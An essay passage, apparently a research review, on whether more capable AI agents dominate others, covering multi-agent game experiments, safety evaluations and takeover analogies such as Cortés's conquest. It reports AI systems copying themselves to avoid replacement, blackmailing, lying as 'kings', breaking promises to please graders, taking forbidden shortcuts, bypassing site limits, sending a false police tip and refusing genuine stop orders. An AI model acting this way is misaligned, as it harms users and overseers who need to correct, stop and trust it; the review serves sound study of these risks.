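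Size is a rough measure of intelligence, especially here, since the 8-billion-parameter model belonged to an older generation than one of the small ones. Even so, the experiment shows how better reasoning can hurt an agent's survival if it uses up more than it brings in. Scarcity didn't help the larger models either. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the small models still lasted all 30 rounds in the competitive version, while the two larger models lasted 9.2 and 7.2.

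In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only the 8-billion model did this, four times in total. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, so it hardly ever helped the agent. Its rarity is therefore consistent with the claim that agents fight when fighting helps them.

In the competitive version, the agents more often advised several rivals to attempt the same job while planning to do something else themselves. Rivals that followed this advice would have had to share a reward.

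### Crowding round a shared resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compares whole populations of agents with one another, so it doesn't test whether a more intelligent agent can outwit a less intelligent one.

Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try for a resource that has between one and six slots. If there are enough slots for everyone who tries, those who tried gain a point and those who stayed away lose one. If too many try, the resource overloads, and those who tried lose a point while those who stayed away gain one. Each agent uses a small language model to forecast demand, and a separate setting determines how far it follows the forecast or does the opposite.

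In the simplest population, the agents tossed biased coins. The experiments made populations more sophisticated by adding different language models, letting agents adjust their settings as they won and lost, and letting like-minded agents form groups. The populations that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than the coin-tossers when there was less than about half a slot per agent, but hardly ever overloaded it when there were more slots.

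This happens because agents with similar settings tend to move together. When the agents could form groups, they usually split into two groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents arriving together overload a resource with two slots but not one with four.

With a single slot, the population with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Agents that each had a random one-in-seven chance of trying to use it would have overloaded it in only about 26%. However, the random agents had an advantage, because Johnson set their chance of trying to the number of slots divided by the number of agents, so that average demand equals the number of slots. The other agents did not have either number.

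Agents that followed their forecasts did very well out of this failure. They won in 84% of rounds, but staying away from an overloaded resource also counts as a win. The single slot worked properly in only 8.5% of rounds, so these agents must have won at least 75% of all rounds by staying away. They gained mostly by leaving the slot to others, who overloaded it, and this is close to the opposite of dominance.

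Johnson's models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, and the GPT-2 models among them date from 2019. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found crowding in much newer models. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two servers. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish. The first server could take six and the second could take two. The first server had been out of order, but all the agents saw a record showing that it now worked.

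With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the first server in all 24 trials in which they also knew that a recovered server would stay available. Each time, six jobs got done and the second server went unused. Any one agent would have done better at the second server, where it was certain to succeed, than at the first, where its chance was two in three. But if identical agents all follow this reasoning, they may all crowd the second server instead.

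When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, the agents spread out more and completed more jobs, at least with two of the models. In the hawk-dove game, too, a difference unrelated to strength can keep equally strong players from fighting.

This doesn't contradict Johnson's finding that diversity can do harm. Places were plentiful here, with eight for nine agents, and Johnson's diverse populations also did well under that condition.

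### The power to take last

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used four copies of the same model so that they wouldn't differ in intelligence, and gave one copy a better position. The design adapts Cox and colleagues' experiment with human bosses and kings to a pool of money that grows back.

The pool starts at $120 and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. Three agents each take up to $30 without seeing what the others take. The leader then sees what is left and can take up to $30 of it as a boss, or all of it as a king. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left in the pool. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it.

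Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
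| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven models sustained the pool in every run among equals, but seven of them never did with a king. The clearest comparison comes from GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3, which always succeeded under a boss and always failed under a king. In both conditions the leader was the same model and moved at the same point in the round, so the only difference was the limit on how much it could take.

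A selfish king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the other three take $12 each, which leaves $84. If the king takes all of it in the first round, its payoff is 28 and the game is over. If it takes $24, its payoff is 8 + 15 = 23, and the pool refills to $120. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth and last, it earns 281, about ten times what it gets by taking everything in the first round.

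GPT-4o's kings behaved much like this. In a typical successful run, the king took about $15 a round until the final one, when it took about $75 and wrote that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. The earlier restraint that preserved the pool therefore looks more like foresight than kindness.

GPT-5's kings had the same incentive. In a separate quiz, each of the six models that Borah tested, including GPT-5, preferred a sustainable plan to taking the maximum immediately at least 92% of the time. Yet with GPT-5 as king, the pool lasted only 3.8 rounds on average, and the four agents together earned $185, compared with $942 under a boss. Even if the king had collected the entire $185, it would have earned less than the average agent under a boss, which earned about $236.

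The weaker agents were also to blame. Under a king, GPT-5's three weaker agents took more than a sustainable equal share in 64% of their turns, compared with 8% under a boss. In the reasoning Borah sampled, they often treated restraint as futile when the king could take everything anyway. This resembles the distrust Hobbes listed among the causes of conflict.

The weaker agents often took more instead of yielding, so the king's power frequently failed to produce dominance in the strict sense. The rules also gave the king its power from the start, so the weaker agents never lost a contest to it.

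Kings that could misreport the size of the pool did so in 94% of rounds. Borah had nearly invited them to lie by saying in the prompt that the announced figure didn't need to match the true one. The pool was usually collapsing. Lying made no clear difference to how long it lasted but gave the king a larger share of it.

Borah also compares the models with human kings, but uses the wrong figure for the humans. The $18.16 reported as their average take is only the amount they took above the $30 limit on other players. They took about $48 in all, so GPT-4o's $17.40 in the first round was far more restrained than human behaviour, not close to it. However, the humans played only once, so they had no future rounds to protect.

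### Who gives way to whom

Barkett (2026) studied yielding more directly in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two models rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), saw each other's rating and could then change their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. In some pairs, one model was called a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee.

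The stronger model was GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Barkett ran each combination of models and titles about 500 times:

| First model and second model | Titles | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
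| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Barkett concludes that ability outweighs status, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred about three-quarters of the time whatever its title. The figures support only part of this. Ability alone produced almost no hierarchy, since the two models deferred about equally often when their titles were equal or absent. The stronger model deferred much less than the weaker one when it held the senior title. When the weaker model held that title, the two deferred at roughly the same rate. Titles could therefore reinforce an advantage in ability but couldn't reverse it.

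GPT-4.1 nano deferred far more often to a weaker partner than to a copy of itself. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities, but that would predict less deference to a weaker partner. The models also had little evidence of each other's ability, because each saw only the other's rating and, in most versions, a description of its role. A simpler explanation may be that two copies of one model will often give the same rating, so neither can move towards the other. Different models presumably disagree more often, which gives both more chances to defer.

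The size of the gap depended heavily on the wording of the titles. In a pilot experiment, describing the models' credentials and expertise produced a gap of only 6 percentage points. The 35-point gap between identical models appeared after Barkett rewrote the descriptions to specify whose judgement should take precedence, so the junior model was largely following instructions. The models also had nothing scarce to compete for, since one could keep its opinion without taking anything from the other.

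Roles also outweighed ability in an experiment on larger groups. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of language models grow over 100 steps while the agents answered questions or debated. Each agent decided how much communication to accept from the others. When stronger and weaker models from the same family worked together, the stronger ones usually became more influential. But agents assigned to explain answers gained more influence than agents assigned to check them, even when the explainers ran on a weaker model.

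The rules of this experiment helped early leaders, because the more prominent kind of agent was more likely to come up as a possible partner. The results therefore can't show that language models would create this rich-get-richer process by themselves, but they do show that an assigned role can help an agent become influential even when a more capable one is available. When the influential agents were unreliable, their false claims spread through the network.

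### Strong models among weak ones

Few experiments test whether stronger models take advantage of weaker ones. Li, Acquisti and colleagues looked for this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). They ran 20 simulations, each covering a year, of rival vending-machine businesses. The agents, usually four to a simulation, were drawn from 13 models. They sold to the same customers and could email one another.

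Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. A model's rank in business performance didn't predict how often it sent such emails, and there was no evidence that stronger models singled out weaker ones to exploit.

Scarcity seemed to matter more. Being low on stock multiplied the odds of a bad email by 1.58, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. But the link was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when models from other companies classified the emails. Li and colleagues also measured dishonesty rather than dominance, and a stronger model could have taken most of a weaker one's customers without sending any dishonest emails.

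More capable models don't reliably cooperate better either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes groups of ten copies of the same model working on a task in which they lost nothing by helping each other. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general ability had no clear relationship to performance on the task, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate one.

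These experiments suggest that position and assigned roles affect who gets what more reliably than intelligence does. In Hansen and colleagues' economy, extra reasoning used more energy than it earned, and ability produced a clear gap in deference only when accompanied by a title. By contrast, the right to take everything changed the outcome for nearly every model.

This comparison between intelligence and position is unfair, however, because a king has unlimited power over the pool, whereas a model with 9 billion parameters is only somewhat more capable than one with 4 billion, if at all. The tasks also give a more intelligent agent few ways to use its advantage. It can answer exam questions and rate film reviews more accurately, but it can't invent a way to think that uses less energy or persuade its rivals to give up their energy permanently.

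### Role-play, instructions and scale

A model told it is a king may imitate the kings in its training data. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels. The pool still survived in all five runs with GPT-4o and collapsed in all five with GPT-4o mini, so the royal title doesn't explain the difference between them. But Borah didn't repeat the test with GPT-5 or the other two models that always succeeded under a boss and always failed under a king.

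Role-play is harder to rule out in Barkett's experiment, which closely follows a well-known psychology experiment from 1972. Barkett acknowledges that the models' training data almost certainly included that work, so the models may have been reproducing what they had learned about how juniors and seniors behave.

Instructions can matter even more than roles. Hansen and colleagues ran their economy again but told the agents to maximise the total energy of all the agents. No agent had donated anything in the competitive version, but in this one they made 59 donations over five runs to restart the two larger models, which lasted 19.2 and 10.4 rounds on average. One small model spent 29% of its turns on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Because both versions used the same models, these results are weak evidence about whether language models are selfish or generous by nature.

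*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that most models can follow an explicit order to play the best response to a given payoff formula, but that such an order leaves them little strategic thinking to do. In its games, models tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a situation in which one side's gain wasn't the other's loss.

An experiment where the researcher supplies a selfish goal can test the incentive claim, which takes an agent's goal as given, but it can't support the drive claim. Borah's experiment is a little more informative on the drive claim, because the prompts gave each agent a payoff formula without telling it to maximise its payoff. GPT-4o's king wrote in the final round that its goal was to maximise its payoff, so it had supplied that goal itself.

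Another weakness is the small number of runs. Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times, as did Borah. Borah also set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, and some of them, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash as king, produced the same results in all five runs, which is hardly better evidence than a single run. When Borah repeated part of the experiment with more randomness for two models, GPT-4o mini's kings still destroyed the pool every time, while GPT-4o's success rate fell to 80% at the higher settings.

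Most of the models are also small or old by late 2026 standards. Newer ones might waste less energy on reasoning, or might realize sooner that an empty pool is bad for a king. Claude Haiku 5.5's crowding at a single server suggests that newer models still make some mistakes of this kind, but it doesn't show how they would use a king's power.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that a group of agents counts as a society only if it has four features: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom for agents to make their own decisions, and a large population whose members keep interacting. They think no existing system has all four. For example, one simulation had 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative goals.

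Johnson's agents would probably fail the autonomy test, because their language models only forecast a number and ordinary code turned the forecast into a decision. Lee and colleagues give a similar reason for excluding trading programs that rigidly follow preset strategies. They also say that two or three agents haggling over prices are too few to be a society, which would exclude Barkett's pairs.

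The number of agents matters less for studying dominance than for studying some other things, such as polarisation. Two agents are enough for a dominance relationship if they meet repeatedly. Barkett's models met only once, so repeated meetings would have helped more than additional agents.

Numbers do matter in resisting a stronger agent, as when human foragers join forces against a bully. Borah's three weaker agents could only choose how much to take before the king did. They could not talk to one another, punish the king or go elsewhere.

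## AI agents in markets, safety tests and everyday use

People have begun to let language models bargain over real goods for them. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had copies of its model Claude buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

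Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time and didn't tell the employees how they differed. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was about 12% or 13% of it. One person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and for $38 when represented by Haiku.

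The people on the losing side didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If each person had chosen by coin toss, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

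More capable agents made or saved people money, but telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Both results come from a small market of volunteers who worked together.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses, with only the seller knowing the wholesale price. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price by roughly 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by an average of 9.5%.

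The 9.5% is the drop in the sale price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and a strong agent sells it for $100, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit by almost half, from $20 to $10.50.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 conceded a little more on price, sold more often and made the largest total profit, 13.3 times that of the weakest model, GPT-3.5. Some of the weaker models' losses came from their own mistakes. One small model agreed to spend more than its owner's budget in almost 12% of cases, and some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price.

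### Whether a better deal is dominance

These gaps are not dominance in the strict sense. Haiku's owner got a poor price for the bicycle, but this was a single sale that the agent could have refused. Agents usually reach a deal, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, 98.9% of which ended in agreement. The agents captured about 95% of the gain available to the two sides together, before counting the cost of delay, but this figure doesn't show how evenly they split it.

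The freedom to refuse an offer is more useful to a buyer who can go to another seller. Each buyer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment faced only one seller. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents can search for businesses, ask questions and buy. Its designers built it partly to study how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. In a market like that, a buyer with a weak agent can turn down a bad offer and find another seller, as long as the agent recognizes that the offer is bad.

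Small gaps could still grow into control if traders reinvest what they gain. Suppose two shops start with the same amount of money. Once a month, each spends everything on stock and resells it for 5% above the fair price. The first shop's agent buys at the fair price, while the second's pays 2% too much. After two years, the first shop has 3.2 times what it started with and the second has twice. After five years, the first is more than three times as rich as the second.

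Even then, the richer shop can't make the poorer one do anything. An agent gains control over others when it spends its repeated gains on something they can't do without. If the richer shop buys the only warehouse in town, for example, the poorer shop has to accept its terms or close.

The losing side in such a market can replace its bargainer with a better one, but only if it can afford the better model and notices that it is losing, which the employees with Haiku mostly didn't. Zhu and colleagues worry that people who can pay for stronger agents will get better deals and pull further ahead. If so, the dominant party would be the agent's owner rather than the agent, which gets nothing.

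### Do models want to survive?

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel Prize winner, told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself onto another server after learning it was about to be replaced. He concluded that "they want to survive like we do."

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* traces this story to a test by Apollo Research. The testers had given the chatbot the goal of spreading renewable energy and told it to do so at all costs because nothing else mattered. The chatbot then read an invented company email, which said that the company was abandoning the goal and shutting the chatbot down, and explained how it might copy itself. On this reading, the chatbot was acting out a scenario in which people had supplied both the goal and the means of pursuing it.

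Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document Anthropic published about Claude 4, so he may have had a different test in mind. He argued in his defence that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on the details of one test.

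The Apollo test supports this defence better than it supports his original remark. The testers gave the chatbot a goal about energy, and it treated its own survival as a means to that goal. But they also told it that nothing else mattered, which took away any reason to hold back, and the email supplied most of the plan. So the test shows that a model can act on Hinton's reasoning when somebody lays it out, but gives little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted. "Like we do" is a much stronger claim, since people generally want to go on living even when they have no task to finish.

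Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that a person asked to fetch a coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence alone produces such behaviour, but it is less reassuring about an agent that cares only about getting the coffee.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and thinks a system can care about its survival only if, like a living body, it must keep maintaining itself or fall apart. Survival would then have to be its central concern, not a subgoal. Today's chatbots aren't like this, because what they write has no effect on whether they continue to exist. He may well be right about caring, but a system can protect itself without caring about survival, as Russell's coffee robot does when it disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee.

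Anthropic has proposed another explanation for a related case, the test in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If both claims are correct, the model was imitating stories more than working out what would serve its goal, and further training was enough to stop it.

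### Pleasing the grader

A model may also behave well in a test because it expects good behaviour to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that measured how much such expectations matter. The researchers trained two copies of o3 on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task over honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that made them choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

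With an earlier version of o3, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions had not gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

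A model like this acts more like a subordinate than a tyrant, since it adjusts its behaviour to suit whoever grades it. But Højmark and colleagues point out that it might seek approval only to protect some other aim. It would then have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect that aim. In the extreme, it might try to take over the grading. Their result also makes safety tests harder to trust, because a model that shows no interest in power may only be doing what it predicts the testers will approve of.

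### How often models take more than they should

The best measurement so far of unprompted resource-seeking and similar behaviour comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). The researchers gave ten models seven computer jobs that looked ordinary, partly to make the models less likely to suspect a test. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The prompts never suggested the shortcut, but the models took it in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%.

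The researchers also varied the conditions. Each version below had 210 attempts:

| Version of the job | Times a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the incentive claim, because permission was the same in both and the behaviour nearly disappeared when it no longer helped with the job. They also show that 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Reviewers judged 83 of the 86 cases to be genuine attempts to get the job done, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first.

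Two of Google's Gemini models took the shortcut about 17% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero cases in 168 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, or 18 cases a day for a company running a thousand such jobs daily.

In one job where the normal way to finish was blocked, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Credits that one team takes are no longer available to the other, so this comes close to taking something from a competitor. But the other team had no agent that could object, so the case doesn't show one agent yielding to another.

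*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a computer system, over 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks in which a model had sought power it didn't need, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After removing the cases they rejected, the rate ranged from 0 to 5.56%, depending on the model. Gathering unnecessary resources was rarer, averaging 0.87% before any such correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it was sometimes just confused and started on a list of upcoming tasks before anyone had asked it to.

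In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that poor results would lead to their termination. If the models had a human-like drive to survive, the threat should have made them take more power. The flagged rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and its output openly gave the reason.

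But the same study also found that models often refused genuine orders to stop. Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of genuine security alerts telling it to abandon its task, because it took them for attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused about 40%. Azarm and colleagues don't count these refusals as power-seeking, and the models gave security reasons for them. Whatever the reason, such a refusal would be a problem for someone trying to stop an agent in an emergency.

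### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had done things it shouldn't have on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted real forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on its tools. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

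Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, by the company's account, most of the behaviour was a kind of persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have been clumsier in one case, when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It appeared to be making up sample content, and the police system marked the tip as spam.

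Finishing a task is the motive that best fits this record. The published accounts don't describe Claude trying to outrank anyone or storing up access for later. Anthropic had reached a similar view of some more serious cybersecurity incidents in its September assessment. It found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet.

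Training may have encouraged Claude to bypass safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. If those rewards contributed, the behaviour would be as much a learned habit as a calculated step towards a goal.

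Finishing a task can still use up what other people need. Police time is a rival resource, unlike the restricted data. Detectives who followed up the false tip would have had less time for real tips, even though Claude had no use for that time.

Trying to finish an assigned task doesn't explain everything the models did. In separate case studies, Anthropic describes models that pursued a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. These models weren't trying to gain rank either. Anthropic chose which incidents to publish, inferred motives from transcripts, and hasn't finished its review.

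### Owners, rules and budgets

All these agents worked for somebody. An Opus agent in the staff market couldn't keep the money, buy itself more computing power or shut Haiku out of the next sale, however well it bargained. So although none of the agents tried to gain control, we can't tell whether they had no reason to or just no opportunity.

The tasks in Azarm and colleagues' tests were also short. A model had at most 25 turns per task and ten tasks in a row, so it would have gained little from lasting control of the system. The researchers suggest that tasks lasting days or weeks might give power-seeking more opportunity to emerge.

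An owner's orders can also make an agent seem more domineering than it is. If a company told its agent to buy every warehouse in town, the ambition would be the company's. Even a long record of such takeovers would be poor evidence of what the agent would do with a different owner or no owner at all.

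## What could change if machines far surpass humans

All the agents in those tests had owners who could switch them off, and none was much more capable than the people around it. A machine far more capable than humans might not keep following anyone's orders. Nobody has observed such a machine, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and analogies.

The weak have often restrained the strong by joining together, but this gets harder as the gap in strength widens. In the earlier example, stopping a bully was worth 2 to each of 20 adults, who shared the danger of confronting him equally. Once the total danger passes 40, each adult bears more than 2, and they do better to give in even if all 20 would act together. Doubling the group raises that limit only to 80, so the coalition has to grow as fast as the danger does.

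A program could also form a coalition with copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that copies with identical goals would in effect be a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. Unlike human allies, these copies would have no differences in interests to overcome.

A machine could be far more intelligent than people without being more powerful. A brilliant program on one disconnected computer could do very little. It would need hardware, money or human helpers to overpower people, and people control nearly all of these at the start. Salib and Goldstein therefore sort machines by power. People can reliably control low-power systems. Moderate-power systems might win a fight with humanity but would run a real risk by starting one, and high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity.

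### One machine in control, or many

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world. If the holder uses it, the result could be a singleton, his term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Otherwise, several powers might remain, none able to overrule the rest.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely if machines improve very quickly, because the leader could finish before anyone caught up. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rivals could. If the doubling time fell to one month, its tasks could be 64 times as long. Being able to complete longer tasks is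 not the same as having power, and rivals can copy or steal a leader's methods, but a modest head start would still matter more if progress sped up.

An agent with a decisive strategic advantage won't necessarily use it. Bostrom notes that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have had such an advantage, or been close to one, yet it didn't take over the world. This is evidence against the claim that dominance is inevitable, at least for human governments. But some of the reasons people hold back, such as caring less about each extra unit of wealth, might not apply to a machine. Tarsney also expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with near-absolute power.

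### Gorillas and land

Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Gorillas lose land because people clear forests for farms, timber and mines, not because people hate gorillas or enjoy outranking them.

Gorillas losing forest to farmers is a good illustration of the incentive claim, but it isn't dominance in the strict sense, because the gorillas never learn to yield to the farmers. The loss may be worse for them than yielding to a rival that leaves them some forest.

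The analogy between humans and gorillas is weaker as evidence about intelligence alone. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, and humans existed for a very long time before they seriously threatened gorillas. They gained that power over many generations, as their numbers grew and they built up tools and knowledge. A machine might need much less time, since it could start with most of what people have written down.

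People can try to design machines and choose the machines' goals, whereas gorillas did neither with humans. People also protect some gorillas, partly because they care about them and partly because tourists pay to see them.

### Cortés and his allies

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with only a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a far larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans, even though some of his enemies had more cannons.

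Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of Cortés's success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. A machine might therefore be able to take over without godlike powers if it had an advantage over people similar to the one Cortés had over his enemies.

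However, Cortés relied on far more than 500 men. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies took part in the final assault, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the force. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an article for Oxford University Press, that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied warriors, food and a refuge.

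The historian Camilla Townsend agrees in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Spaniards needed these allies, but thinks technology kept the allies on their side. Steel armour stopped most arrows, and a few horsemen could turn a losing battle into a rout. During several weeks of fighting on open ground, only one Spaniard died of his wounds. Cortés burned villages that resisted him, and ships kept arriving with more men and weapons. But the Spaniards' advantage in battle depended on the terrain. When the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan along its narrow causeways, they killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards.

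Smallpox killed people on both sides, so Townsend doesn't think it decided the war. Afonso's victories didn't depend on an epidemic either. Smallpox could still have left the survivors less able to resist Spanish rule afterwards.

Other historians dislike the question of how so few Spaniards defeated an empire. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books that focus on shifting alliances and play down technology and disease. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. If that is right, the conquest shows less about what a tiny force can do alone than about what it can do by joining a war that many others already want to fight.

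Townsend attributes the Spaniards' better technology to the much earlier start of farming in Eurasia, not to any difference in intelligence. The conquest therefore shows that a gap in power much smaller than the one between people and a far superior machine can be enough for one side to dominate the other, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence alone would create such a gap.

The story also shows how the weak can fail to unite. Tlaxcala had good reasons to side with Cortés against a hated neighbour. Its leaders expected the loose, indirect rule usual in the region, but Spain imposed direct control. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, where one group of people uses AI advisers to defeat another, and the advisers are effectively in charge by the end of the conflict.

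### Trade and law between unequals

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between people and a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want, as a game with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

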